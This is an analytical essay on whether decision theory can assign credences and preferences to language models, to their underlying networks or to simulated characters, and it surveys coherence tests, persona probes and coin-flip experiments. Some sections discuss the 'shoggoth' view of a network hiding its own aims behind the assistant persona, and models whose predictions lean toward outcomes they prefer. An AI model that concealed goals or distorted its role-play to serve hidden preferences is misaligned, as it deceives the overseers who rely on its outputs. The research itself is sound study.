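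Even after a breach, the choices could still come from a single ranking applied with errors. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a chooser who always picks a over b and b over c but is evenly split between a and c. The sum is 2.5, which no mixture allows, yet in every pair the chooser picks the option that the ranking abc places higher at least half the time. The three characters at the start are the reverse case, because they fit a mixture but have cyclic majorities. So before she picks a test, the researcher needs a view on whether the answers vary because one chooser makes errors or because there are several choosers, which is part of what she wanted to find out.

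Pooling can also hide incoherence. Suppose a model always picks whichever option it reads first. If the researcher lists a before b, b before c and c before a, the model's choices form a cycle, and its probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a sum to 3. If she reverses all three lists, they sum to 0. Neither set of answers fits any mixture of rankings, but averaging the two sets gives an even split on every pair, which such a mixture can produce.

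Wasson and colleagues found something similar in real models. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse, using seven categories of violation such as physical harm and disloyalty. They used six blocks of examples, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model. They turned reasoning off and read the choice probabilities directly from the first token of the answer. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted one, and all four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini's average fitted even though none of its 12 separate sets did.

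Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. Some of the disagreement between blocks may be reasonable, since the examples in different blocks describe different acts, and averaging treats all the acts in one category as a single option. But this doesn't explain the failures within blocks, or why reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

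An analysis can easily include such averaging, as the earlier experiment by Song and colleagues did. They tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on pairs of gambles. They separately analysed each of six ways of writing the gambles, but added together the answers for the two orders of presentation. They found only 11 clear violations of transitivity. However, a model that always took the first gamble would have chosen each gamble in a pair in ten of the twenty trials, which violates neither the majority standard nor the mixture standard.

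### Blending beliefs and desires

A mixture keeps the characters separate. If we instead blend them into one agent with intermediate credences and utilities, and attribute those to the network, that agent can reject an option that every character chooses.

Suppose that character A supports Red and character B supports Blue in a football match that can't end in a draw. Each can go to the match or to the cinema. Watching their own team win is worth 10 to each of them, watching it lose is worth −10, and the cinema is worth 5. Each is 90% sure that their own team will win. A expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 from the match, and so does B, so both go. A blended agent that averages their credences and utilities has a credence of 0.5 in a Red win. The match is worth 0 to it whoever wins, because one character's 10 cancels the other's −10, so it goes to the cinema.

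Unequal weights lead the blended agent to choose the match only if they are very unequal. If we give A's credences and utilities a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w, the match is worth 8 × (2w − 1)² to the blended agent. With a split of 90 to 10 this is 5.12, just enough to beat the cinema. If the cinema were worth 7.9, one fan would need over 99.6% of the weight. As the cinema's value approaches 8, the weight needed approaches 100%.

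Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved a general result of this kind. They looked for a procedure that turns the members' credences and utilities into a group's, under four conditions:

- The group's credences depend only on the members' credences.
- The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
- If all the members have the same credences, the group adopts them.
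- The group never chooses an option when another is better by every member's own lights.

The only procedures that satisfy all four are dictatorial, so that the group simply takes over one member's credences.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion from rankings. He took one fixed group whose members all satisfy Savage's axioms, and required the group's ranking to satisfy them too and to respect unanimous preferences. He also assumed affine independence, which means roughly that one can't reproduce any member's credences, or any member's utilities, by combining those of the others. Again, the only solutions are dictatorial. If the group must also prefer an option whenever one member prefers it and no member objects, there is no solution unless the members share the same credences or the same utilities. Without affine independence, other solutions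 may exist.

Economists debate whether a group ought to respect unanimity in cases like the football match, where the fans make the same choice only because they disagree about both the facts and the stakes. There is less to debate when we are describing a model's choices. If both characters always choose the match, the pooled record contains only that choice, and describing the agent as preferring the cinema would contradict the record.

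That same record also fits other descriptions, such as an agent who has a credence of 0.5 in a Red win and assigns every match a utility of 8. Neither character has that credence or that utility. So a pooled record can be coherent and still yield a credence that none of the characters in it holds.

The ways around the impossibility results don't seem to give us the credence we wanted. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, showed that the problem disappears if utility may depend on the state in any way. In the football case we could add up the two fans' expected utilities, giving 16 for the match and 10 for the cinema. But this sum gives A's wishes nine times the weight of B's if Red wins, and one ninth if Blue wins. The combined utilities therefore depend on the result, much as the value of money depended on the weather in the rain case, and for the same reason the ranking no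 longer determines a credence. Mongin also tried an intermediate theory that allows some state-dependence but keeps credences determinate. The impossibility results also hold in this theory, although he needed stronger technical assumptions to derive them.

Others weaken the requirement to respect unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to choices where the members agree on the relevant probabilities, which permits averaging both credences and utilities. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, averages utilities but combines credences geometrically, by multiplying them, taking a root and rescaling, so that the group also responds rationally to new evidence. With equal weights, both methods give the football group a credence of 0.5 and a preference for the cinema, although both fans went to the match. The methods may give a committee good advice, but they don't accurately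 describe the fans' choices.

### Theorems for a finite list of choices

Savage's theorem needs an infinite ranking of acts, which no experiment can supply. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore proposes testing language models with theorems that apply to finite data. Each theorem gives a condition that a list of answers satisfies if and only if some agent of a specified kind could have given those answers. If a model's answers satisfy the condition, no other test of the same answers can rule out that kind of rationality. Andrews also turns each condition into a penalty that is zero when the condition holds, so a developer could train a model to reduce the penalty. The method needs no correct answers or human ratings.

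The simplest version uses de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities obey the laws of probability if and only if nobody can construct a set of bets that makes the speaker lose in every case. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. Someone can then sell it two bets for 0.30 each, one that pays 0.50 if it rains and one that pays 0.50 if it doesn't. The seller collects 0.60 and pays out 0.50 whatever the weather, so the model's penalty is a certain loss of 0.10.

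Afriat's theorem concerns spending. Suppose an agent has 10 units of money. When apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, it buys two apples and four pears. When apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8, leaving money for more fruit, so no utility function on which more fruit is better explains both choices. Afriat showed that the choices fit some such function if and only if they contain no contradiction of this kind, including contradictions that involve a longer chain of purchases. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A common measure of how badly an agent violates it is the fraction by which we must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears, which is 20% here.

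Echenique and Saito's theorem comes closest to Savage's aim because it tests credences and utilities together. Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay one unit if it rains and tickets that pay one unit if it doesn't. The agent is never risk-seeking and values money equally in any weather. If rain tickets cost twice as much as dry tickets and the agent still buys more rain tickets, its credence in rain must be at least 2/3. If it buys more dry tickets when the two cost the same, its credence in rain can be at most 1/2, so no single credence fits both purchases. The general condition extends this reasoning to any number of purchases and states, and a computer can check it efficiently. Andrews knew of no study that had applied such a test to a language model's choices. Passing it would show that at least one credence function fits the model's choices, though often many will.

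All three tests require knowing which answers belong together. Andrews advises researchers to fix a role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and to test coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that probabilities should be consistent across roles. In the football example, fan A states 0.9 for a Red win and fan B states 0.9 for a Blue win. Each fan's probabilities can be coherent. But if we pool them, someone can sell the supposed single agent a half-unit bet on each team for 0.45 apiece, collect 0.90 and pay out 0.50. The penalty of 0.40 comes entirely from treating two fans as one agent.

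The advice makes the data usable, but it also assumes an answer about who holds the credences. If they belong to the network, a sentence assigning it a role is just more context, and contradictions between roles are contradictions in the network's beliefs. Leaving them out would make the network look more consistent than it is.

Andrews treats wording differently. He says that if a model gives a different answer to the same formal problem when the researcher rephrases it, the violation should "count". This is a sensible standard for a developer, who wants rewording to make no difference but may be happy for a cautious adviser and a bold one to disagree. But it doesn't show that a change of role changes the chooser and a change of wording doesn't. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the consistency of GPT's spending choices held up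 across different ages and genders in the prompt but was sensitive to how the prompt described the choice. This is little evidence about whether the chooser changed, because two characters can be equally consistent while wanting different things.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent who chooses from explicit budgets, whereas tests of language models use the prompt in place of a budget. This creates a difficulty because the role is part of the prompt. We can treat a change of role either as giving the same agent a new problem or as giving the problem to a different agent.

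Giving a model a role may not determine which character it simulates. The prompt "You are a forecaster" fits both a timid forecaster and a reckless one, and a model that starts afresh with every question could answer as either. If its answers then violate the theorem's axioms, the violations would be attributed to a single forecaster who may not exist. If a developer trains a model to reduce the penalty for violations within each role, later tests may well find that the roles are coherent. But that coherence would come partly from the developer's decision to group choices by role, so it would not be evidence that this grouping was right before training.

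### Comparing groupings fairly

Trying several groupings and keeping the most coherent is a poor way to choose one, because splitting a set of choices can remove contradictions but never add them. Sixty spending choices contain 1,770 pairs in which one choice could contradict the other. If we divide them into three roles with twenty choices each, only 570 pairs remain within the roles. If we give every choice its own agent, no pairs remain, so all sixty agents count as perfectly rational. Similarly, the two fruit baskets no longer contradict each other if we assign one to a pear-lover and the other to an apple-lover.

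The comparison has to hold the size of the groups constant. A researcher could compare the twenty choices made in the doctor's role with many sets of twenty choices drawn at random from all three roles, using the same menus each time because some combinations of budgets make contradictions almost impossible. If the doctor's choices contain clearly fewer violations than the mixed sets, his role captures some real structure. If they contain about as many, separating his choices from the others has only made the sample smaller. The researcher should also avoid averaging more answers in one grouping than in another, since averaging can itself produce coherence.

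Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used both kinds of control but compared models rather than characters. He put five moral questions to 39 models over 161 rounds. In each round, the model chose one of 100 combinations of answers, and the trade-offs between the questions changed from round to round. He compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same menus. Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of the random datasets, while about two would be expected to be if all 39 had chosen at random.

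Next, Seror built 500 datasets, each roughly as large as the original ones, by drawing about twenty choices from each of these seven models. In each dataset, he sorted the models into types so that a single utility function could explain all the choices within a type. Any two models shared a type in 24% to 48% of the datasets. The highest figure was for versions of Gemini, Qwen and Mixtral, which come from three different companies and are not plausibly one agent. Pooled choices can therefore be coherent because they come from one agent or because different agents have similar preferences.

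A researcher can instead judge a grouping by how well it predicts new choices. The researcher fits credences and utilities to some of the choices in each group and uses them to predict the rest, preferably including questions with new wording. This removes the automatic advantage of small groups, because a group with very few choices gives poor estimates. Merging choosers who differ also makes the predictions less accurate, because the fitted agent resembles none of them. The researcher has to decide on the groups before seeing the answers, because with enough groups, any set of choices can be sorted into coherent groups afterwards.

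Prediction also lets us group credences and utilities differently. In the rain case, we could give the doctor and the gambler separate utilities, measured with coin bets, but a single credence in rain. We would then check whether that credence predicts where each switches between the rain bet and a sure sum. If both value money linearly but switch at different sums, no shared credence can predict both switches, because any shared credence would give them the same switching point.

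## Would the theorem describe the underlying network?

If a single credence in rain predicted the bets of both the doctor and the gambler, it would be natural to attribute that credence to the network that writes both characters. A preference ranking also needs options, but it isn't obvious what the network chooses between. The characters receive the units, and the network produces only a set of probabilities for the next token. So if it has options at all, they are the different sets of probabilities it could have computed.

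### Credences about text

Developers train a base model to minimise its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Take the passage "Offered a sure 8 units or the rain bet, the gambler takes the". Suppose that such passages continue with "bet" with probability p and with "money" otherwise, and that the network gives "bet" a probability of q. Its expected loss is

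−p × log q − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.8, for example, it is 0.500 when q is 0.8, 0.526 when q is 0.7 and 0.545 when q is 0.9 (using natural logarithms). Log loss therefore works like the payment scheme Herrmann and Levinstein described, under which forecasters do best by stating their actual credences.

The most direct way to apply decision theory to a base model is to treat it as one of these forecasters. Its utility is minus the log loss, and its credences are the probabilities it outputs for how a text continues. These credences automatically obey the laws of probability, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, and the probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

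However, this description fits any program that outputs probabilities, even a network with random weights. We copy the credences from the outputs, so the outputs are bound to be best given those credences. Savage derived utilities from an agent's choices, whereas here we take the utility function from the developers' training method. We never check whether the network would accept a higher loss in exchange for something else.

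Even if we accept the description, it doesn't give us a credence in rain. A probability of 0.8 for "bet" is a credence about whether the gambler will bet. He may be 90% sure of rain when a competent forecaster would put it at 30%. If we add a sentence saying that he has lost his nerve, the network's 0.8 should fall, although nothing about the weather has changed. It shouldn't move if we add that clouds are gathering where he can't see them, even though that makes rain more likely.

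Even if we have the network continue "The next morning it", the probability it gives to "rained" is still about the text. If novelists make it rain at funerals more often than it really does, a good predictor of novels will give rain at funerals a higher probability than its real frequency. The network might also give 0.6 to "rain" after "Tomorrow we expect" and 0.6 to "dry" after "Tomorrow will be", because the two openings tend to come from different kinds of document. These probabilities are consistent as credences about text but would be inconsistent as credences about tomorrow's weather.

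### Credences about the world

A training objective doesn't determine what a network represents internally, though. Log loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score however they compute them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a network can't continue well unless it has learned to multiply. Similarly, a network that predicts weather records well may need an internal estimate of the chance of rain, separate from its estimates of what various authors would write about it.

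To show that the network itself holds a credence in rain, we would need to find an internal state that responds to evidence about rain but not to evidence about who is speaking. It should keep its value when the gambler replaces the doctor, and altering it should shift both characters' bets in the same direction.

Information seems to pass from the network into characters who aren't supposed to have it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked five models from the GPT and Gemini families to play survey respondents and rate obscure real items, such as psyllium husk, and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". They specified in the prompt that the respondent had never heard of the item, and in a separate check on two of the models, the characters never claimed to know a real one. Yet when the facts about a real item were favourable, the characters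 rated it 0.32 points higher than its invented counterpart on a seven-point scale, averaged over 88 pairs.

When the facts were unfavourable, the result depended on the question. Characters rated harmful household chemicals 0.57 points below their invented twins when asked about the hazard, but rated brands with a bad record 0.63 points above theirs when asked whether they would buy from them. Familiarity probably explains the result for brands. The chemicals are better evidence that the characters' ratings drew on facts the network had learned. The invented names are not a perfect baseline, because even when the model played no character, it rated names modelled on favourable items higher than names modelled on unfavourable ones. Sharing a source of information also doesn't imply sharing credences, since two people can read the same encyclopaedia and trust it to different degrees.

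Other work suggests that the relevant internal states do change with the character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that when a model plays someone with the worldview of another era, its internal representation of truth shifts only partway towards the character's beliefs. We would expect no shift if the network had fixed credences and the character changed only what it said, and a complete shift if each character had entirely separate credences.

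Such representations may track what the current character favours rather than what is true. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which tasks the model Gemma-3-27B would choose to perform. The probe also scored true statements about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When they told the model to play a compulsive liar, the false statements scored higher by nearly as much. A researcher who had tested this probe only on the assistant could easily have mistaken it for a measure of what the network believes.

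### Does the network have aims of its own?

According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour this explains. In particular, they ask whether the network has any agency beyond that of its characters. Agency here means roughly having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them.

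On one extreme view, the theorem would describe the network, which is pictured as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing the assistant as a mask. The network plays the assistant for its own inscrutable reasons and could stop. It would then have its own preference ranking, but most choices it made in character would be poor evidence of that ranking, because it would make them only to keep up the performance. We would have to look for places where the network distorts the performance to serve its own preferences, as an actor playing Hamlet might by adding a line that calls for higher pay for actors.

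At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system or a physics engine, which runs the characters and has no aims. In the strict version, even a post-trained network is a pure predictor. In a looser version, the network can have small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking. In either version, the network itself ranks outcomes only by probability, as a forecaster does.

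Marks and colleagues also describe a middle position in which post-training produces a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the 2024 Olympics come up.

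If a researcher offered this model bets on past sporting events, its choices would reveal near-certainty about who won in 2023 and ignorance about who won at the 2024 Olympics. Alice knows both and Bob knows neither, so no character has this combination of credences. It would also be odd to attribute the combination to the network, because the network has the information about the Olympics and uses it whenever Alice speaks freely.

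On two further views, something other than the assistant shapes its choices, but that something isn't alien. On the first, another human-like character is playing the assistant, and the theorem would describe that character rather than the network. On the second, the network is writing a story with a plot, such as one in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt. A tendency towards certain endings could then look like a preference in the choice data, even though no character in the story has that preference.

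Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect little agency outside the characters. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already had, and adapting an existing character is a simpler way to fit the training data than building a new agent. They admit that the first reason may weaken as developers do more post-training, and that reinforcement learning has produced skilled chess and Go players from networks trained without any human games. They also leave aside the view that even a base model is an agent that predicts text for its own ends. Such a network would score as well as an honest predictor, so log loss couldn't rule this view out, but nothing in their post supports it.

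### Preferences outside the assistant's turns

If the assistant alone has preferences, they should affect only what the assistant writes. Marks and colleagues tested this by giving post-trained models text in which the assistant isn't speaking. When they entered "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sentence as part of a computer file and completed the file's formatting instead of writing a poem. They say such continuations usually look like a base model's and show no sign of coherent goals, and they count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

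One exception comes from a test in which a user's message says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model must do. Heads means a harmless probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off at "it came up", so the model is predicting the user's next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Marks and colleagues repeated the test in 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks that the model prefers with each of five that it avoids and assigning heads and tails both ways. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. In another exception, Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when asked to continue a document that began as instructions for making anthrax, although the document was not a conversation.

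It is hard to tell whether the coin-flip result shows a preference. The tokens that a network predicts become the text, so a high probability for "heads" could be a forecast that the user will report heads, or a choice to make the text go that way. Expecting a fair coin to land heads because you want it to is wishful thinking, but an author who writes "heads" because she likes where the story then leads has made no mistake. We can't tell these cases apart from a single probability, just as we couldn't separate the doctor's credence from his utilities using a single bet.

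Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. He combined ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and ran each pair in four versions to cancel out any effect of the word "heads" or of which task came first. He measured bias as the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one. Bias was close to zero in the base models, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. In the post-trained models, it varied a lot and mostly grew with model size. It was slightly negative in Gemma 3 4B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 in Qwen 2.5 14B, which gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83% on average.

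The bias seems to come from the assistant. Nguyen also asked six of the models, as the assistant, which task in each pair they would rather perform. They always favoured the harmless one, but by different margins, and the coin-flip bias tended to be larger for the harmful tasks the assistant was most averse to (a correlation of 0.62). He then tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful advice on a narrow topic. The users in the training data made ordinary requests, and the training adjusted only the assistant's replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on dangerous sports or risky investments reversed the bias, to −0.14 and −0.17. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it reduced the bias only modestly.

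Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for their results. The network may have acquired preferences that mirror the assistant's, it may have learned to write stories that go as the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes. Nguyen says his results don't show whether the assistant's character is leaking into a neutral predictor or the predictor itself has become biased. He suggests training models to have different characters and checking whether the bias changes with the character. The experiments with fine-tuned models come close to this test. The reversal in Llama fits a bias that belongs to the character. The bias that remained in the larger Qwen could belong to the network, or fine-tuning may just have changed the assistant less in that model.

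Nguyen also estimated what each layer of one network, OLMo 3.1 32B, would predict if it were the last. In the base model, the bias towards the harmless task reached 0.31 near the end of the network, and the remaining layers cut it to 0.10. The network may only have learned that people in its training text ask for harmless things more often. Even so, its output was nearly neutral while its internal state was less neutral, as we would expect from the point about training objectives.

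### Is there one mind behind the characters?

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the network has no unified psychology apart from its characters. They want to show that the characters have minds, and if the network had a mind of its own, we wouldn't need to attribute minds to the characters. When Roberta and Callum play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons, we can predict the game from the players' beliefs and desires, including their beliefs about their roles, without giving the queen and the bard minds as well. If the network were like Roberta, we could likewise explain the assistant's behavior without giving the assistant a mind.

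Keeling and Street conclude that no single mind is performing the character, and they give two reasons. One comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that ten steps of a conversation might run in ten different data centres. Successive messages may go to different copies of a network or to models of different sizes. They may also take different paths through a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for any given input.

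This argument doesn't work for copies with the same weights. A preference ranking is a pattern of dispositions, and identical copies have identical dispositions. Keeling and Street use this point to defend the characters against Birch, saying that a character survives a switch between functional duplicates, and plausibly between models that are similar enough. If duplication preserves the character's preferences, it should preserve the network's too. A lasting preference stored in the weights doesn't need to be carried from copy to copy, because every copy already has it. Keeling and Street therefore couldn't rule out such preferences by replying that the text of the conversation carries the character between copies while nothing comparable carries the network's state of mind.

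Mixture-of-experts models add little difficulty. The mechanism that selects the sub-networks is part of the trained weights, so the whole system still turns each text into one set of probabilities. Different paths might lead to inconsistent choices, but we would have to test for this. Models of different sizes, however, have different weights and may rank options differently. Birch's point is a good reason not to pool all of a chat service's outputs, but it doesn't settle whether each network has a ranking.

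Keeling and Street's other reason is Marks and colleagues' finding that post-trained models, outside conversations, continue text much as base models do. The cat-poem test is weak evidence because its prompt gives the network no choice between outcomes it might care about. The coin-flip test does give it such a choice, and a preference appeared. Marks and colleagues think their observations provide little evidence for choosing between the views.

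Keeling and Street have a stronger argument from simplicity. If the preferences that appear outside the assistant's turns are the assistant's own, as Nguyen's correlations suggest, then positing a second mind behind the assistant doesn't improve our predictions. This is a good reason not to posit one on present evidence. But a representation theorem requires only a ranking, and a network could have a ranking without having anything we would call a mind.

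### Trade-offs that survive a change of character

If the network had a ranking of its own, its trade-offs would have to stay the same whichever character was speaking. The most relevant data come from Gilg and colleagues, who had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, as the default assistant and as six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. They fitted a separate set of utilities to each character's choices. The correlations between these sets ranged from −0.27, for the slacker and the sadist, to 0.51, for the mathematician and a power-hungry strategist. The assistant's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the sadist's. No single ranking of the tasks comes close to fitting all seven characters' choices.

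The characters did share some machinery inside the network. Gilg and colleagues took the probe they had trained on the assistant's choices and applied it to the network's activations while the network played the sadist. The probe's predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at 0.24. By strengthening the probe's pattern in the activations for one task and weakening it in those for the other, they could move the probability that a character chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%. In terms of Elliott's robot, the characters seem to use the same desire compartment with different settings, which doesn't amount to sharing a preference. The sharing may also be limited, since probes hardly transferred between the default assistant and a sadist trained into the weights of a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

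Gilg and colleagues also looked for a hidden agent. If the assistant were always present beneath the other characters, a probe's errors should lean towards the assistant's preferences. The errors leaned at least as much towards the mathematician's. But the comparison covered only the preferences of the seven characters, so it could miss a common element that resembled none of them.

A better test would divide each character's utilities into a part of its own and a part common to all, then use the common part to predict the choices of a new character. This could work even if the characters differ in most of what they want. Suppose that the doctor, the gambler and a villain who claims to enjoy cruelty would all give up 2 units to avoid a 10% chance of the model having to write malware. The villain's role doesn't explain this, so it would be evidence of a preference that belongs to the network.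 But the assistant's preferences could also be affecting how the model plays the villain. To tell these apart, a researcher could train several different assistants from one base model and check whether the characters would still give up 2 units. She could also look for the preference in text with no assistant or user, such as a story about two strangers tossing a coin, a test that Nguyen leaves for future work.

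Credences need a slightly different test, because characters with different information should disagree about rain. If the network had its own credence, the characters' credences would be pulled towards one number in a way that their roles don't explain. Lee and colleagues found a pull of this kind in their survey ratings, but we can't infer from a difference of 0.32 points on a seven-point scale what number the characters are being pulled towards. To find that number, we would have to measure each character's utilities with coin tosses and then offer the characters bets.

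## Would the theorem describe each simulated character?

The gambler might have a credence in rain even if the network that generates his text has none. The choices in the text are his, and within one conversation they may well form an orderly ranking. But Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all the options, and the sentence or two a user writes to create him leaves open how he would choose between most pairs.

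### Many characters behind one prompt

*Simulators*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a network trained on text to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and goal-directed animals. The post calls the network a simulator and its characters simulacra. It argues that a network trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own. Several characters can share a scene, and a character can vanish when the scene changes. According to janus, the network doesn't want what its characters want, since it would just as readily write a character with the opposite goals, or an accident that ruins the first character's plans.

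Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this picture to chatbots. The simple version of their account compares a chatbot to an actor playing a character, but they think the comparison misleads in one respect, because an actor studies a definite part in advance, while a network is never fixed to one character. Many characters fit the text so far, and the network's probabilities for the next token reflect all of them. Each sampled reply rules out some characters or makes them less likely. Shanahan and colleagues call this probability distribution over characters a superposition, and they take no position on whether the network explicitly represents any of them.

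Their example is the game of 20 questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object at the start, but a chatbot that keeps no hidden notes only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

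A character's preferences may be like that object. Suppose a prompt fits two kinds of doctor equally well, and both value money linearly. One has a credence of 0.7 in rain and prefers the rain bet to a sure 6 or a sure 5.5. The other has a credence of 0.5 and prefers either sum to the bet. If a researcher asks about the two sums in separate conversations, then in a quarter of the pairs the doctor will choose the bet over 6 but 5.5 over the bet, although nobody who likes money would do both. If she asks both questions in one thread (a single conversation with its accumulated text), his first choice settles which kind of doctor he is, and his second is consistent with it.

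So choices within a thread may be coherent even when choices from separate threads are not. But this coherence isn't quite enough for the theorem to describe the doctor as it would a person. A person's choice to take the bet reveals a preference they already had, while the doctor's choice helps determine which doctor the rest of the thread contains. The researcher could check this by rewinding the thread to just before the first choice and sampling again. If a different but equally coherent doctor appears, there was no single credence for the first choice to reveal.

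### Is the character only an illusion?

Birch's point about data centres is mainly an argument against characters. As Keeling and Street report it, users get a powerful impression of a companion who is present throughout a conversation, although only the text carries over from one step to the next. Birch thinks a written record is the wrong kind of link between earlier and later mental states. A doctor who takes over a patient and reads the previous doctor's notes doesn't become the previous doctor. He concludes that the lasting companion is an illusion, related to our impression that the triangles in a simple animation have goals.

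Keeling and Street also reply that the character's mind is in the conversation rather than inside any network. The character's earlier states affect its later ones through the text. For example, if a user scolds the assistant for being condescending, it may apologise profusely if it is condescending again.

This continuity isn't enough for a decision theorist, who needs a character's preference ranking to stay the same while it is being measured. Keeling and Street count a character as continuous even if it gradually becomes someone quite different, as a child does in growing up. If a few losses make the gambler cautious, he is still one continuous character, but no single ranking fits both his early and late choices. Birch's argument does little to undermine the theorem, which doesn't need a persisting mind.

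Keeling and Street's positive case uses interpretationism, a view they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict its behaviour, weighing accuracy against effort. They test it on the Dungeons & Dragons game in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire to keep order at court, but not by monitoring Roberta's neurons. This seems to make the Queen a candidate for having a mind.

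But the players' own beliefs and desires predict the game equally well. Keeling and Street prefer this explanation to one with four minds because it posits fewer minds and works in more situations. For example, if Cadenza starts discussing the Navier–Stokes equations, Roberta may stop the game to talk about the rules, and the Queen's desires can't explain why Roberta does this.

They think conversations with a language model differ because no player stands behind the character, and the user isn't just projecting a mind onto it. To support the second point, they compare the assistant with Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from the beliefs and desires he attributed to it, the brothers would have no reason to agree. But two users with theories about the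 assistant can test them against its answers.

However, the Queen also answers back, and two people watching the game would form similar views of her. So the distinction between her and the assistant depends entirely on the claim that the network, unlike Roberta, has no mind.

Even if that claim is right, we can also predict the doctor by assuming that the network produces what a cautious doctor would plausibly say. This rival explanation is more economical than Keeling and Street's because it posits no mind except the user's. It also works better when the pretence fails, for instance when a character shows knowledge that his role excludes. Keeling and Street explain the game by its players for the same two reasons. They also accept this kind of explanation when a user just writes "You are a pirate", since the instruction and the network's function as a predictor seem enough to account for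 the pirate talk. It isn't obvious why a longer instruction should require a different kind of explanation.

They could answer that we have to work out what a cautious doctor believes and wants in order to work out what he would say, so we are still predicting from his attitudes. But Callum also has to work out what the Queen wants, and they don't think this gives her a mind. To treat the doctor differently, they would have to say that pretended attitudes need a real mind to contain them, and that where there isn't one, the attitudes must be the character's own. This seems very doubtful, because a network might represent what a doctor would believe without anyone believing it.

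An interpretationist can also attribute beliefs to the language model rather than to a simulated character. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider a user who tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model might add that Lu teaches students and reads French. They argue that an interpretationist can explain this most easily by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor, and they never mention a character.

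Lederman and Mahowald offer standards that we could apply to characters. A good explanation must be accurate, easy to use and able to predict behaviour in many circumstances that we can specify independently. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to is easy but predicts almost nothing new. To meet these standards, the doctor's fitted credences and utilities should predict his later choices better than someone who had read only his prompt could. Otherwise, they add nothing to the stereotype.

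### Preferences that the prompt leaves open

Suppose the doctor in the prompt is 52, works in a small town and double-checks everything. We might guess he would take a sure 6 over the rain bet, but we can't infer from the description whether he would rather bet on snow in Oslo or on a strike in Lyon.

One response is that the network completes the doctor's ranking, because it assigns a probability to each answer for any pair of options. This fits Keeling and Street's view that a character's psychology consists of the conversation so far together with the network's dispositions to continue it. The theorem would then describe the doctor as written by a particular network. A different network given the same description might produce a doctor who ranks Oslo and Lyon the other way.

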